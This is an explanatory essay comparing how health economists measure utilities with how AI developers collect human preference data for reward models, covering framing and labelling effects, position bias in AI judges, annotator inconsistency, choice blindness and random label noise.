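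In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (May 2026), Zhao, Lin and colleagues tested two methods with the same judges and the same objects, although the objects were paintings and not model responses. They recruited 15 experts to judge 150 Chinese paintings on qualities such as composition and brush technique. Each expert scored 50 paintings from 1 to 5 and also compared them in pairs. The researchers then measured how far the experts' rankings agreed, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Agreement averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, and it was higher for comparisons in 14 of 15 combinations of painting type and quality judged.

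Part of that advantage could come from the number of judgments, since an expert scored each painting once per quality but saw it in about 24 pairs. When Zhao and colleagues gave both methods the same number of judgments, comparisons still had an advantage. Experts may agree on which painting is better but disagree about what deserves a 4, and comparisons remove that second disagreement.

Comparisons alone cannot put a ranking of flower paintings and a ranking of landscapes on a common scale, just as they cannot for reward scores from two different prompts. The researchers used ratings to supply that scale, taking paintings whose scores the experts largely agreed on as fixed points for the rankings. With these fixed points, two ways of turning comparisons into scores gave results that differed by an average of 0.16 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.28 without them.

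The three studies can all be right if comparisons and ratings measure overlapping things but have different weaknesses. Separate groups of crowdworkers judging similar responses often disagree, whichever method they use. Trained annotators who do both tasks in one sitting are much more consistent, and experts agree more on how responses rank than on their scores. None of the studies shows how often the same people would reverse their own verdicts if they judged current models' responses on separate days. Reversals could be more common with stronger models, because their responses to a prompt are often closer in quality.

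### Loss aversion as a bias and as a training objective

Prospect theory has also entered the training of language models, but for the opposite purpose. Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) in 2024. It needs no pairs and no separate reward model. Developers start with single responses that someone has marked as desirable or undesirable, for example with a thumb up or down, and adjust the language model to maximise a value modelled on prospect theory:

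value of a desirable response = λ_D × σ(β(r − z))

value of an undesirable response = λ_U × σ(β(z − r)).

Here *r* measures how much more likely the model has become to produce the response since training began, and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. The reference point *z* is the model's average drift from its starting version, and β controls how quickly the value levels off on either side of *z*. Training raises *r* for desirable responses and lowers it for undesirable ones. The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much desirable and undesirable responses matter. If λ_U is twice λ_D, avoiding a bad response counts twice as much as producing a good one, which is loss aversion as in the headache example.

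Health economists who correct for loss aversion treat it as a distortion in people's answers about the value of a health state, and try to subtract it. KTO includes loss aversion in its objective, as a feature of how people value outcomes. Both choices can be reasonable. A health service wants to know how bad headaches are for the people who have them, regardless of how those people feel when an interviewer asks them to give up years of life. One harmful or absurd reply may well annoy a chatbot's users more than one good reply pleases them, and a developer may want the model to reflect that.

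The parallel is limited because KTO does not measure anyone's loss aversion. Its two weights are equal by default, and developers often change them just because they have more examples of one kind than the other. Its reference point comes from the model's probabilities, not directly from what a user expected to read. Lipman and colleagues, by contrast, spent much of each 55-minute session estimating how each student weighed gains against losses.

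Ethayarajh and colleagues report that KTO matched or exceeded training on pairs for models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. Health economists can't test a corrected utility in a similar way, because nobody can check it against the true value of a year with headaches. The KTO test was not neutral, though, because it relied partly on GPT-4 comparing pairs of responses, and Bansal and colleagues' results suggest that a different method of judging could have ranked the models differently.

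## How much do wording, labels and order change the answers?

People can choose differently between the same two treatments depending on whether they read about survivors or deaths. In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, McNeil and colleagues (1982) asked 238 patients with chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine they had lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation. Some read that of 100 people who have surgery, 90 survive the treatment, 68 are alive after one year and 34 are alive after five years. For radiation, the figures were 100, 77 and 22. Others read the same outcomes as numbers of deaths, which were 10, 32 and 66 for surgery and 0, 23 and 78 for radiation.

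Of those who read about survivors, 75% chose surgery, compared with 58% of those who read about deaths. This is a framing effect, a change in answers caused by how the same facts are worded or presented. It appeared in all three groups, including the physicians. McNeil and colleagues thought the immediate risk of surgery explained it, because the step from 0 deaths to 10 feels larger than that from 100 survivors to 90.

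*Numbers do not add up!* (Macchi and Zulato, 2021) offers a different explanation. The researchers repeated the experiment with 150 students in Milan and found a much larger shift: 81.3% chose surgery when they read about survival, but only 20.0% did when they read about deaths. Students of medicine and statistics shifted too. Many students who read about deaths complained that the numbers made no sense. They had added the figures together, although the 32 deaths by the end of the first year after surgery already include the 10 during treatment. Adding the figures gives 108 deaths per 100 patients for surgery and 101 for radiation, which makes radiation look safer. The correct five-year totals are 66 deaths for surgery and 78 for radiation.

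Macchi and Zulato then listed only the additional deaths in each period (10, then 22 more, then 34 more), and the framing effect disappeared. The original wording had apparently changed what many students believed about the treatments, whether or not it also changed how they felt about them. Clearer wording can correct this kind of misunderstanding, but it would not help if people understood both versions and still reacted differently.

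These experiments recorded treatment choices, not utilities, so the 17-point drop in McNeil and colleagues' study can't be converted into QALYs. A standard gamble also involves chances of survival and death, so similar wording could matter there, but only a study that measures utilities can show by how much.

### Labels, time horizons and search order in utility measurement

McNeil and colleagues also varied whether participants saw the names of the treatments or only the figures. Participants found surgery more attractive, relative to radiation, when the treatments were named. They were evidently drawing on ideas about surgery that went beyond the survival figures.

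Naming a disease can also change the utility people give a health state. In 2012 the health economist Donna Rowen and colleagues asked members of the British public to value the same health states by time trade-off, with a cancer label, an irritable bowel syndrome label or no label. The cancer label lowered the values of severe states but not of mild ones, and the bowel label made no significant difference.

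The lower values are not obviously mistaken. Someone who reads "cancer" may think of relapse or an early death, which real patients also fear. But an economic analysis normally counts a shortened life separately, in the number of years lived, so using a utility that already reflects an early death would count it twice. Leaving the name out also has a drawback, because respondents then know only what the description includes, and the short descriptions in the Global Burden of Disease surveys omit a lot.

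The length of time in the question matters too. In a time trade-off, 7 healthy years out of 10 and 28 out of 40 both give a utility of 0.7. Analysts treat the two as interchangeable, which is correct only if people give up the same proportion of a short period as of a long one. Matza, Boye and colleagues (2015), in *The time horizon matters*, tested this with three descriptions of osteoarthritis of the hip. British participants valued each description over ten years and also over roughly the remaining lifetime they expected, which the researchers rounded to 20, 30, 40 or 50 years. These are the average utilities from the second and larger round, with 101 people:

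| Osteoarthritis | Time trade-off, 10 years | Time trade-off, expected lifetime | Standard gamble, 10 years | Standard gamble, expected lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Moderate | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Severe | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.36 |

Across both rounds, utilities were lower for the longer period in 11 of 12 comparisons, by 0.01 to 0.09, and five of these differences were statistically significant. In the first round everyone answered the ten-year questions first, so practice or tiredness could have explained the result. Matza and colleagues randomised the order in the second round and still found lower values for the longer period.

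The differences are modest but large enough to matter. Curing moderate osteoarthritis for ten years gains 2.6 QALYs if its time trade-off utility is 0.74 and 3.2 if it is 0.68, nearly a quarter more. Discounting could explain the drop in the time trade-off value, but it does not affect the standard gamble, where the value for the severe state also fell, by 0.08. Perhaps each year of severe pain seems worse when people expect no end to it.

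More participants also distinguished between the states when the period was longer. On the visual analogue scale, all 101 participants placed moderate osteoarthritis below mild. In the time trade-off, only 52 gave it a lower utility over ten years, and 63 did over an expected lifetime. That increase could be due to chance, but the first round showed a larger, statistically significant increase, from 32.5% to 54.3%.

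An interviewer must also decide where to start looking for the point of indifference. Suppose a respondent finds anything from 6 to 8 healthy years about as good as 10 years in the impaired state. An interviewer who works down from 10 healthy years will stop at 8 and record a utility of 0.8, while one who works up from zero will stop at 6 and record 0.6. In 1998, Leslie Lenert and colleagues compared a search that moved steadily in one direction with one that alternated between high and low offers, and showed that the search procedure can change measured utilities.

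### Changing what people look for

For preference data, the clearest experiments on wording use a driving game. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, showed people pairs of short paths that a vehicle could take across a grid and asked them to choose one path from each pair. The vehicle loses 1 point per move and gains 1 for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. Participants learned these rules by playing the game before they judged any paths.

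A person who knows the rules can still judge a path in at least two ways. One is to count the points scored along it. The other is to ask how good the driver's decisions were. Researchers measure this by regret, the difference between the best final score available at the start and the best final score still available at the end of the path:

regret = best possible score from the start − (points so far + best possible score from here).

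Suppose the destination is eight moves away, so the best possible score is 50 − 8 = 42. A driver who makes three moves towards it has −3 points and can still add 45, so the regret is 42 − (−3 + 45) = 0. A second driver makes three moves in the wrong direction but collects two coins. This driver has −1 points, is now 11 moves away and can add only 39, so the regret is 42 − (−1 + 39) = 4. The second driver has more points so far, even though the first made better decisions.

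This ambiguity matters because the learning algorithm has to assume one way of judging. Most algorithms assume that people compare the points earned so far, and model their choices with the same logistic formula as the Bradley–Terry model. If people judge decisions instead, the algorithm may overestimate how much they like coins.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of making people's choices fit the assumption:

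- **Showing.** The screen displayed each path's points so far or its regret. Nobody told participants to use the number.
- **Teaching.** Participants learned to calculate one of the two measures, practised choosing by it and received feedback. In a follow-up, they then judged paths in a different game with a spaceship and new scoring rules.
- **Asking.** The only change was the question. A control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", and the others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

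The next table gives the share of choices that agreed with the measure the researchers were aiming for. The last column compares the reward learned from those choices with the reward learned from the control group's choices.

| Change | Measure | Control group | Changed group | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing | Points so far | 48.6% | 75.3% | Better |
| Showing | Quality of decisions | 55.9% | 75.8% | Better |
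| Teaching | Points so far | 53.7% | 75.5% | Worse |
| Teaching | Quality of decisions | 68.8% | 75.4% | Better |
| Teaching, then a new game | Points so far | 60.0% | 86.3% | Better |
| Teaching, then a new game | Quality of decisions | 72.9% | 72.6% | Better |
| Asking | Points so far | 54.8% | 65.2% | Better |
| Asking | Quality of decisions | 69.9% | 68.7% | Better |

Showing participants a number on the screen shifted their choices by 20 to 27 percentage points, although they were free to ignore it. Rewording the question had a smaller effect. Asking about immediate outcomes shifted choices by about 10 percentage points, while asking about decision-making made no significant difference. The control groups already judged decision-making more than immediate outcomes, which left less room for change in that direction.

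The wording also had an unintended effect. In a version of the game with tunnels that moved the vehicle to a random place, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to draw attention to where each path ended up. The question did not significantly shift choices towards paths that ended in better places, but it did significantly shift them towards paths with better decisions, judged by whether entering a tunnel was a good idea and not by where the vehicle came out.

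Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues judged each learned reward by letting a simulated vehicle follow it and checking whether the vehicle drove almost as well as possible under the true rules. The rewards improved in most cases, but this evidence is weaker than the evidence on choices because they compared success rates on graphs without testing the differences statistically. Only nine people answered each version of the question in the main wording experiment, so one or two unusual participants could affect the result. The reward also improved in two cases where agreement had not risen, which suggests that something other than the intended change affected the results.

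In the one case where the reward got worse, people had done what the researchers taught them, but the randomly generated paths included too few pairs in which only one vehicle finished. The algorithm needs such pairs when it assumes that people count points, and adding 50 artificial ones improved the results considerably. So even consistent answers can produce a poor reward if the comparisons leave out something the algorithm needs.

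People followed the rule about points even though many did not strongly agree with it. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), those who had learned to count points rated that rule 4.2 on average, while those who had learned to judge decisions rated theirs 6.3. The researchers argue that their methods change how people express a preference, not the preference itself. That holds in the game, where everyone has learned the same scoring rules. But an annotator who judges a chatbot's advice has no such rules, and detailed instructions may change what the annotator is trying to reward.

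The game also resembles only some of annotators' work. When an annotator compares two finished replies to one question, the reply that would score better on points so far is usually also the one that reflects better decisions. The two criteria can favor different answers when a model works through a long task in many steps, and the annotator has to decide whether to reward the progress so far or the choices that will lead to better results later.

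Annotators may also answer differently when they know how their answers will be used. In the 2026 version of their paper, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people who believed a system would learn from them changed their judgments, sometimes setting aside their own view to teach it a norm.

### Confident wording and missed errors

The wording of a response can mislead annotators about whether it is true. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. The models wrote some responses under a hidden instruction to sound authoritative and persuasive, some under one to sound cautious and uncertain, and the rest with neither. Crowdworkers then marked whether each response contained a factual error. The researchers checked about 300 responses themselves to estimate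 how many errors there really were.

| Style of response | Factual errors according to crowdworkers | Factual errors according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive responses, where the researchers found the most. Crowdworkers marked the cautious responses as wrong about three times as often as the assertive ones, even though the cautious responses probably contained fewer errors, since they tended to be shorter and made fewer claims.

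The researchers' figures are less certain than the crowdworkers' because they cover only about 60 responses per style, and the people who checked those responses knew what the experiment was about. But the crowdworkers marked errors at different rates across the three styles, which they should not have done if the true error rates were the same.

The crowdworkers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 for each pair of responses, and typical pay across the experiments was just over £13 an hour, which suggests that they spent less than three minutes checking each pair for seven kinds of error. With so little time, it is tempting to trust a confident tone instead of looking something up. Specialists with more time would presumably miss less, although anyone judging a text that is hard to verify faces the same temptation.

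Assertive responses also got higher marks for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68. This may be partly because a good answer can sound more assured. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, sounded more assertive than other models at the same judged quality. They treat this as only preliminary evidence that such training increases assertiveness, because the models also differed in other ways.

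Annotators' overall impression of a response seems to affect their judgment of its details. As an attention check, researchers sometimes showed annotators a response that belonged to a different prompt. Annotators rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual and more self-contradictory than they should have, even though the instructions were to judge each kind of error separately and included almost exactly this case as an example.

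Earlier questions can have a similar influence. One group of annotators gave only an overall score, while another checked for specific errors before scoring. Overall scores followed the listed errors more closely in the group that checked for them first. This is partly expected, because each person's error marks and overall score share the same first impression. But the checklist also changed which model scored highest. Falcon 40B led MPT 30B by 3.79 to 3.76 out of 5 without the checklist, and MPT led by 3.77 to 3.66 with it. Gaps this small could be due to chance, though developers often compare models that are just as close.

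### The order of responses and of rubric items

Someone has to put one response first, and a judge may favour a response because of its place. The effect is easy to add to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(first response wins) = σ(*r*(first) − *r*(second) + δ),

where δ is the advantage of coming first. If δ is 0.4, the first of two equally good responses wins 60% of the time.

The usual test for order effects is to show a judge the same pair in both orders. *FiRE* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a method in which AI judges compare translations, uses two measures. Position consistency is the share of pairs on which the verdict stays the same after the swap. Position fairness is based on how often the judge chooses each position across all trials. Both are necessary because inconsistency alone does not prove bias. If a judge changes its verdict on 20 of 100 pairs, and on 18 of those it chooses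 whichever translation comes first, it favours the first position. If the 20 pairs split evenly between the first and second positions, the judge is probably unsure about close cases.

The order in which possible scores are listed also affects AI judges when they score a single response. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, gave six openly available models a response and a list describing what would earn each score from 1 to 5. They repeated every judgment with the list in ten different orders, arranged so that each score appeared in each place twice. A judge unaffected by order would choose each place 20% of the time. When scoring summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last place 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first place more often than the last, 27.8% to 16.8%, and GPT-OSS-120B was close to even.

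When a judge scored several criteria at once, such as coherence and fluency, a criterion's position in the list also significantly affected its score in 58 of 60 tests. At most, moving a criterion changed its average score by 0.8 points on the five-point scale.

These shifts can change which response ranks first. Xu and colleagues ranked four responses to each prompt by score, once using the usual order of score descriptions and once averaging over ten orders. The top response changed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and the dataset. Some of those changes may only have broken ties, because repeating the same order tends to produce the same whole number, while averages over different orders include fractions. Either way, a developer who trains on the top response would train on a different one.

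Telling the judges to ignore the order made almost no difference, but two worked examples, one at each end of the scale, reduced the bias by about a third. Averaging over several orders worked best, and random orders did about as well as balanced ones. Using three orders improved agreement with human ratings about 70% as much as using ten. Judges that started with little bias did not improve much.

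It is less certain how strongly human annotators favour a response because of its position. A developer can measure this in existing data, provided the software shuffled the responses and recorded their order. Without position bias, annotators should choose the first response in about half of comparisons. In 10,000 comparisons, chance alone would rarely move that share by more than one percentage point, so even a small bias would be visible.

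### What randomising can remove

Showing each response first in half of the comparisons stops position from favouring either one. If two responses' true scores differ by 1 point and δ is still 0.4, the better one wins 80% of the time when it comes first and 65% when it comes second. The average is 72.4%, close to the 73.1% expected without position bias. A reward model fitted to these results would estimate the gap at 0.96 points, so the bias shrinks differences only slightly. If the better response always came second, the estimate would be 0.6.

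Developers have to randomise the order of responses when people judge them, because later processing cannot repair a wrong choice. Before learning a reward, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added a copy of every comparison with the two paths swapped and the label changed to match. This stops an algorithm from learning that the first path is better. But if a participant chose a path only because it came first, both copies record that path as the winner. The problem is worse for a reward model that scores one response at a time, as most do. It receives no information about position, so it learns to favour whatever the responses shown first had in common. If a developer always puts the new model's response first, that could be the new model's style.

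The same remedy works less well for the search in a time trade-off. Starting half of the interviews high and half low prevents the procedure from giving one group of patients higher values than another. For the respondent who finds 6 to 8 healthy years acceptable, it would give an average utility of 0.7, but that is not necessarily the right value. When people compare two responses, an equal mix of the two orders cannot favour either response, because the orders are mirror images. High and low starting points lack this symmetry, so one may distort answers more than the other.

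Changing the order of responses does not remove the effect of an assertive tone, because the tone is part of the response. Adding annotators would not help either if they all tend to trust confident writing, because averaging removes only the errors that differ from person to person. To separate tone from accuracy, a developer needs other information, such as independent fact-checks or versions of the same answer in different tones. Model names are easier to deal with because a developer can hide them, as Arena does.

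Instructions pose a different problem because everyone who works on a dataset normally reads the same ones. A developer could measure the effect of wording by giving half of the annotators a different question, but averaging the two sets of answers would not remove it. "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" are both reasonable questions with different correct answers. A reward model trained on an even mixture would learn neither, so the developer has to decide which question the reward should be based on.

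## Do people give the same answer twice?

Careful wording and random ordering do not help much if the same annotator would choose the other response a day later. The simplest check is to ask people the same question again. Interpreting a changed answer is harder, because the person may have reported a firm view imprecisely or may have had no view until asked.

### Settled and constructed preferences

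Most methods of measuring preferences assume that people already know what they want. On this view, a respondent who gives migraine a utility of 0.7 in March and 0.6 in May has a fixed value near those numbers, which each interview measures with some error. *Knowing What You Want* (2011) calls this assumption an article of faith among researchers who study people's values. Economists formalize it as the axiom of completeness, which holds that people have preferences about any set of options before anyone asks, and that asking does not change them.

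The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often have no existing preference to consult, so they form a judgment while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind. Psychologists call the result a constructed preference. Baruch Fischhoff had argued in 1991 that people develop and clarify their values by trial and error, partly by answering such questions.

Some people have nothing to construct a preference from, but answer anyway to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. The political scientist Philip Converse described such answers, known as non-attitudes, in 1964. He compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times and found that many had answered almost at random.

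These views predict different patterns when researchers repeat a question. If people have a settled value but report it with error, their answers should vary in both directions and the average should stay the same. Constructed preferences should shift when the wording or setting brings other considerations to mind, and may become steadier as people work out what they think. Non-attitudes should produce answers no more consistent than guesses. But someone who sees the same question in the same setting may construct the same answer again, so high agreement between two rounds doesn't prove that the preference existed beforehand.

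### Health utilities on a second asking

Shiell, Seymour and colleagues (2000), in *Are preferences over health states complete?*, repeated their valuation interviews to find out whether health preferences are settled. Most participants gave stable values, but a third deliberately changed their answers and suggested that the interview had made them think harder about their values. Their second answers may be better. If so, averaging them with the first would bring back part of the earlier mistake. The sample was small, with 42 people valuing two health states twice, seven weeks apart, according to Stein, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2006) in *Impact of discussion on preferences elicited in a group setting*.

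Later studies measured agreement in larger groups. The table's figures for hip patients and Australians come from research that Stein and colleagues review. The Indonesian figures come from Purba, Hunfeld and colleagues (2018), in *Test-Retest Reliability of EQ-5D-5L Valuation Techniques*, and the Chinese ones from Xie, Wu and Chen (2022), in *Discrete choice experiment with duration versus time trade-off*.

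| Task | Respondents | Timing | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard gamble | Patients with hip osteoarthritis | Up to four rounds | 0.49 to 0.62 |
| Standard gamble and time trade-off | 92 Australians | Three rounds in five weeks | 0.55 |
| Time trade-off | 226 Indonesians | About 20 days apart | −0.16 to 0.81, depending on the health state |
| Time trade-off | 162 Chinese adults | Two weeks apart | 0.958 |
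| Pairwise choice | The same 226 Indonesians | About 20 days apart | 72.5% identical |
| Pairwise choice | The same 162 Chinese adults | Two weeks apart | 76.4% identical |

For the gamble and the time trade-off, a score of 1 means everyone repeated their first answer exactly. A score of 0 means two answers from one person were no more alike than answers from two different people. The Indonesian and Chinese results for the time trade-off are probably closer than they look, because Purba calculated agreement separately for each health state, while the Chinese figure appears to cover many states at once. Combining states raises the figure because nearly everyone rates severe states below mild ones both times. Only 59.3% of the Chinese respondents' values were identical in the two rounds.

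Individual answers could change a great deal. One Indonesian answer moved by 1.95 on a scale from −1 to 1. The averages barely changed, rising by 0.042 across all health states in the second round, with no significant difference for 82 of the 86 states. However, most states were valued by only about 23 people each, too few to detect a small shift.

Random guessing would give the same pairwise choice half the time, so the Indonesian and Chinese respondents were about halfway between guessing and perfect consistency. The Indonesian respondents' choices also implied a different ranking of aspects of health, such as pain and mobility, the second time, although their time trade-off answers implied the same ranking both times.

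If people construct preferences mainly for unfamiliar things, those preferences should be the least stable. Ryan and San Miguel (2003), in *Revisiting the axiom of completeness in health care*, tested this with a supermarket, a dentist and a bowel cancer screening test, in three rounds three weeks apart. Stein and colleagues report that preferences about the screening test were, if anything, the most stable. In Stein and colleagues' own experiment, 15 people valued health states by standard gamble, discussed their answers as a group and, when allowed to revise them, changed only 16 of 441. This is weaker evidence of stable preferences than it seems, because the first answers were only minutes old and the group could notice if someone changed one.

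### Four kinds of annotator response

*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that developers train reward models on many responses that aren't preferences. It distinguishes four kinds of response and illustrates them with PRISM, a public dataset in which a deliberately diverse group of people rated chatbot replies from 1 to 100. The researchers found 44 cases in which one person rated an identical reply to the same prompt, from the same model, at least 15 points apart, with an average gap of 35 points.

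| Kind of response | Explanation | Ratings of one reply by the same person | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no view to report | An ordinary greeting: 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | The person judges by whatever comes to mind | A noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | The person misunderstood the task or did not read carefully | A reply that only repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 | 4 |
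| Genuine preference | The person has a real view, which may still be unsettled | Agreement with a political statement about insurrection: 63 and 85 | 1 |

Ghafouri and colleagues would drop non-attitudes or give them less weight, ask better questions where people construct their preferences, and correct the task or screen annotators where there are artifacts. Only genuine preferences should count fully as training data. Repeating a question can miss differences in how annotators interpret it. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both may answer consistently even though they are judging different things.

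To study wording, the researchers found three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent in PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. There were 281 cases where one person rated both prompts in a pair, and in 16.7% of them the two ratings were more than 30 points apart. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's output by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown.

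Ghafouri and colleagues then split the annotators by a measure of inconsistency and found that the more consistent half gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average. They report that removing the less consistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. If this is right, averaging all annotators' ratings makes a safety dataset more permissive than its most reliable annotators are.

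### How much of this is really inconsistency?

These examples can't show how common such responses are. The 44 PRISM cases include only pairs of ratings for the same reply that differed by at least 15 points. The researchers classified 57% of these cases as non-attitudes, which doesn't mean that 57% of all PRISM ratings are. One person can also supply several cases, since ratings of 10, 50 and 100 for the same reply make three pairs.

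The categories depend heavily on the researchers' judgment of the content. They looked for non-attitudes where they could imagine no reason for a preference, so it is unsurprising that all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar remarks fell into that category. People with no view about a greeting may still have firm views about medical advice.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report overall rates of inconsistency, but these include reasonable differences. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs of ratings for near-identical prompts differed by at least 15 points. The annotator had seen the same reply both times in only 65 of those 136 pairs, and replies of different quality should get different scores. In PluriHarms, 240 of 673 pairs differed by at least 15 points, but most of the prompt pairs were not equivalent. By the criteria in the paper's appendix, the annotator correctly rated the more harmful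 prompt higher in about 106 of the 240.

Even the equivalent pairs are open to dispute, because one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent. The reactor prompts are similar, but "ignoring alarms" suggests recklessness, while raising power output could be an engineer's goal. Annotators rated the request that mentioned alarms 15 points higher on average, possibly because they saw a real difference.

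The 18.6% depends on a measure that does not use repeated questions. For each annotator, the researchers calculated how much ratings varied among prompts on one theme, such as privacy, and divided this by the variation expected in a random selection of that person's ratings. Suppose one annotator gives every privacy prompt 90, while another gives 20 to mild ones and 90 to serious ones. The second annotator scores as less consistent, but may be paying more attention to how serious each prompt is. Both might repeat their own ratings exactly a week later.

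Some reversals would also occur with any smaller group, because the researchers formed each majority from five randomly drawn annotators. In their simulation, the majority reversed on 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half of annotators, and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. They did not try a random half, which would have shown how many reversals to expect by chance.

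A person's ratings can change without their preferences changing. Someone who rates two responses 87 and 70 in a generous mood might rate them 54 and 40 the next week and still prefer the same one. Reward models usually learn from choices between responses, so repeating those choices is a more direct test of consistency.

### Comparing the same responses again

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) includes a small test of whether people give the same answer twice. Participants compared two responses to questions they had asked ChatGPT. A model such as GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 5 wrote both responses but had access to the participant's personal details for only one. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

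| First answer | Preferred the same response again | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Agreement would be 68% if participants had a favourite in every pair but chose it only 80% of the time. They would then choose the favourite twice in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and the other response twice in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. The same calculation gives about 71% for slight preferences and 85% for strong ones. It ignores ties, which participants could also record. If someone slightly preferred one response and later called the two about the same, that counts as disagreement in the table, although the person may hardly have changed their mind.

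Ten people are too few for a reliable estimate, and with only 75 comparisons, the 15-point gap between slight and strong preferences could be due to chance. But a gap in this direction is plausible, since a small change in attention is more likely to reverse a close choice. The researchers took it seriously enough to train and test their own reward model only on pairs with a strong preference. If the gap is real, it is another reason to keep data on strength of preference, which many developers discard.

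Annotators can be more consistent when a task depends less on their values. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale and did not have to decide which was better. After a substantial delay, they saw some pairs again in reverse order, and every new rating was within one point of the original. This standard is easier to meet than choosing the same winner twice, because a change from 3 to 4 counts as consistent.

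### Choices that people did not make

Another way to test how firmly people hold a preference is to tell them they chose something else. Psychologists have done this with photographs of faces, secretly swapping the chosen face for the rejected one. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, a failure known as choice blindness.

In *Aligning to Illusions* (March 2026), Wu adapted the experiment to preference data. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses. After some of their choices, a new page showed only one response, labeled as their choice, and asked them to explain why it was better. For four pairs per person, the page showed the response they had rejected. Participants pointed out the swap in 18 of 200 cases (9%), and 39 of the 50 never did.

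One participant chose an accurate response about why people call Lucifer the morning star. The page asking the participant to explain that choice instead showed a response that described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate. AI raters, with some human checking, found that 21% of participants' explanations drew on the swapped response, as this one did, while 34.5% drew on the response the participant had chosen and 35.5% were too vague to trace to either. Many participants apparently remembered something about their choice even though they did not object to the swap.

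The experiment is better evidence about explanations than about whether labels are right. A developer who asks annotators to justify their choices may get reasons they thought of afterwards, so a plausible explanation does not show that the preference was firm. The result doesn't mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because Wu changed only the explanation page, after participants had chosen, and did not ask them to choose again. In real annotation work, both responses usually stay on the screen, which would make a swap easier to notice.

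AI judges had a related weakness, so replacing people with them doesn't guarantee firm preferences. Wu told 15 language models that they had preferred the response they had rejected. Nine of them almost always objected, because their earlier answer was still in the conversation. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false statement 1.5% of the time when its earlier answer included reasons, but 51.7% of the time when it contained only the choice. When Wu correctly stated a model's choice but urged it to reconsider, the typical model gave in about 91% of the time.

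### When random error averages out

The usual reply to this evidence is that random errors cancel in a large dataset, and for average health utilities that is largely correct. Suppose respondents' answers about a health state have a standard deviation of 0.20, and retest agreement is 0.55, as in the Australian study. The part that varies from one occasion to the next then has a standard deviation of about 0.13. Averaging 100 people's answers shrinks this to 0.013, so unstable respondents do little harm to a value set.

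Averaging cancels errors that differ from person to person, but not errors that people share. In PluriHarms, 22% of annotators rated two prompts about finding weaknesses in an app more than 30 points apart, but these differences went in both directions, and the average ratings were 48.2 and 49.3. A similar share, 24%, rated the reactor prompts more than 30 points apart, but there the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. With more annotators, the researchers could measure that 15-point gap more precisely, but it would not shrink.

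In pairwise data, even purely random errors have an effect that more data cannot remove. If annotators would choose response A with probability *p*, and a fraction ε of the labels are reversed at random, the probability that a label favours A becomes

p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p).

If A wins with probability *p* = 0.8 and 30% of labels are reversed, its probability of winning drops to *p*′ = 0.62. That is still above half, so a reward model trained on enough data will rank the two responses correctly. But under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between their scores falls from 1.39 to 0.49.

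In a separate experiment, Wu randomly reversed some of the labels in Anthropic's public dataset of about 160,000 comparisons, trained two small reward models on the result and found much the same pattern. The usual test of a reward model is its accuracy, or how often it scores the response annotators chose above the one they rejected. Accuracy fell only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. With half reversed, the labels contained no information, and accuracy fell 17.4 points to about chance. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses shrank much faster. For the smaller model, it halved with 16% of labels reversed, and for the larger one, with 33%.

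So a developer who checks only accuracy could miss a serious loss of information. The model's own scores don't reveal this loss either. Wu had each reward model pick the best of up to 64 responses. Even the model trained on random labels gave its picks higher scores as the number of responses grew, but a model trained on the original labels scored those picks no higher than randomly chosen responses. Real reward models are usually much larger than the two in this experiment and may be less affected by label errors.

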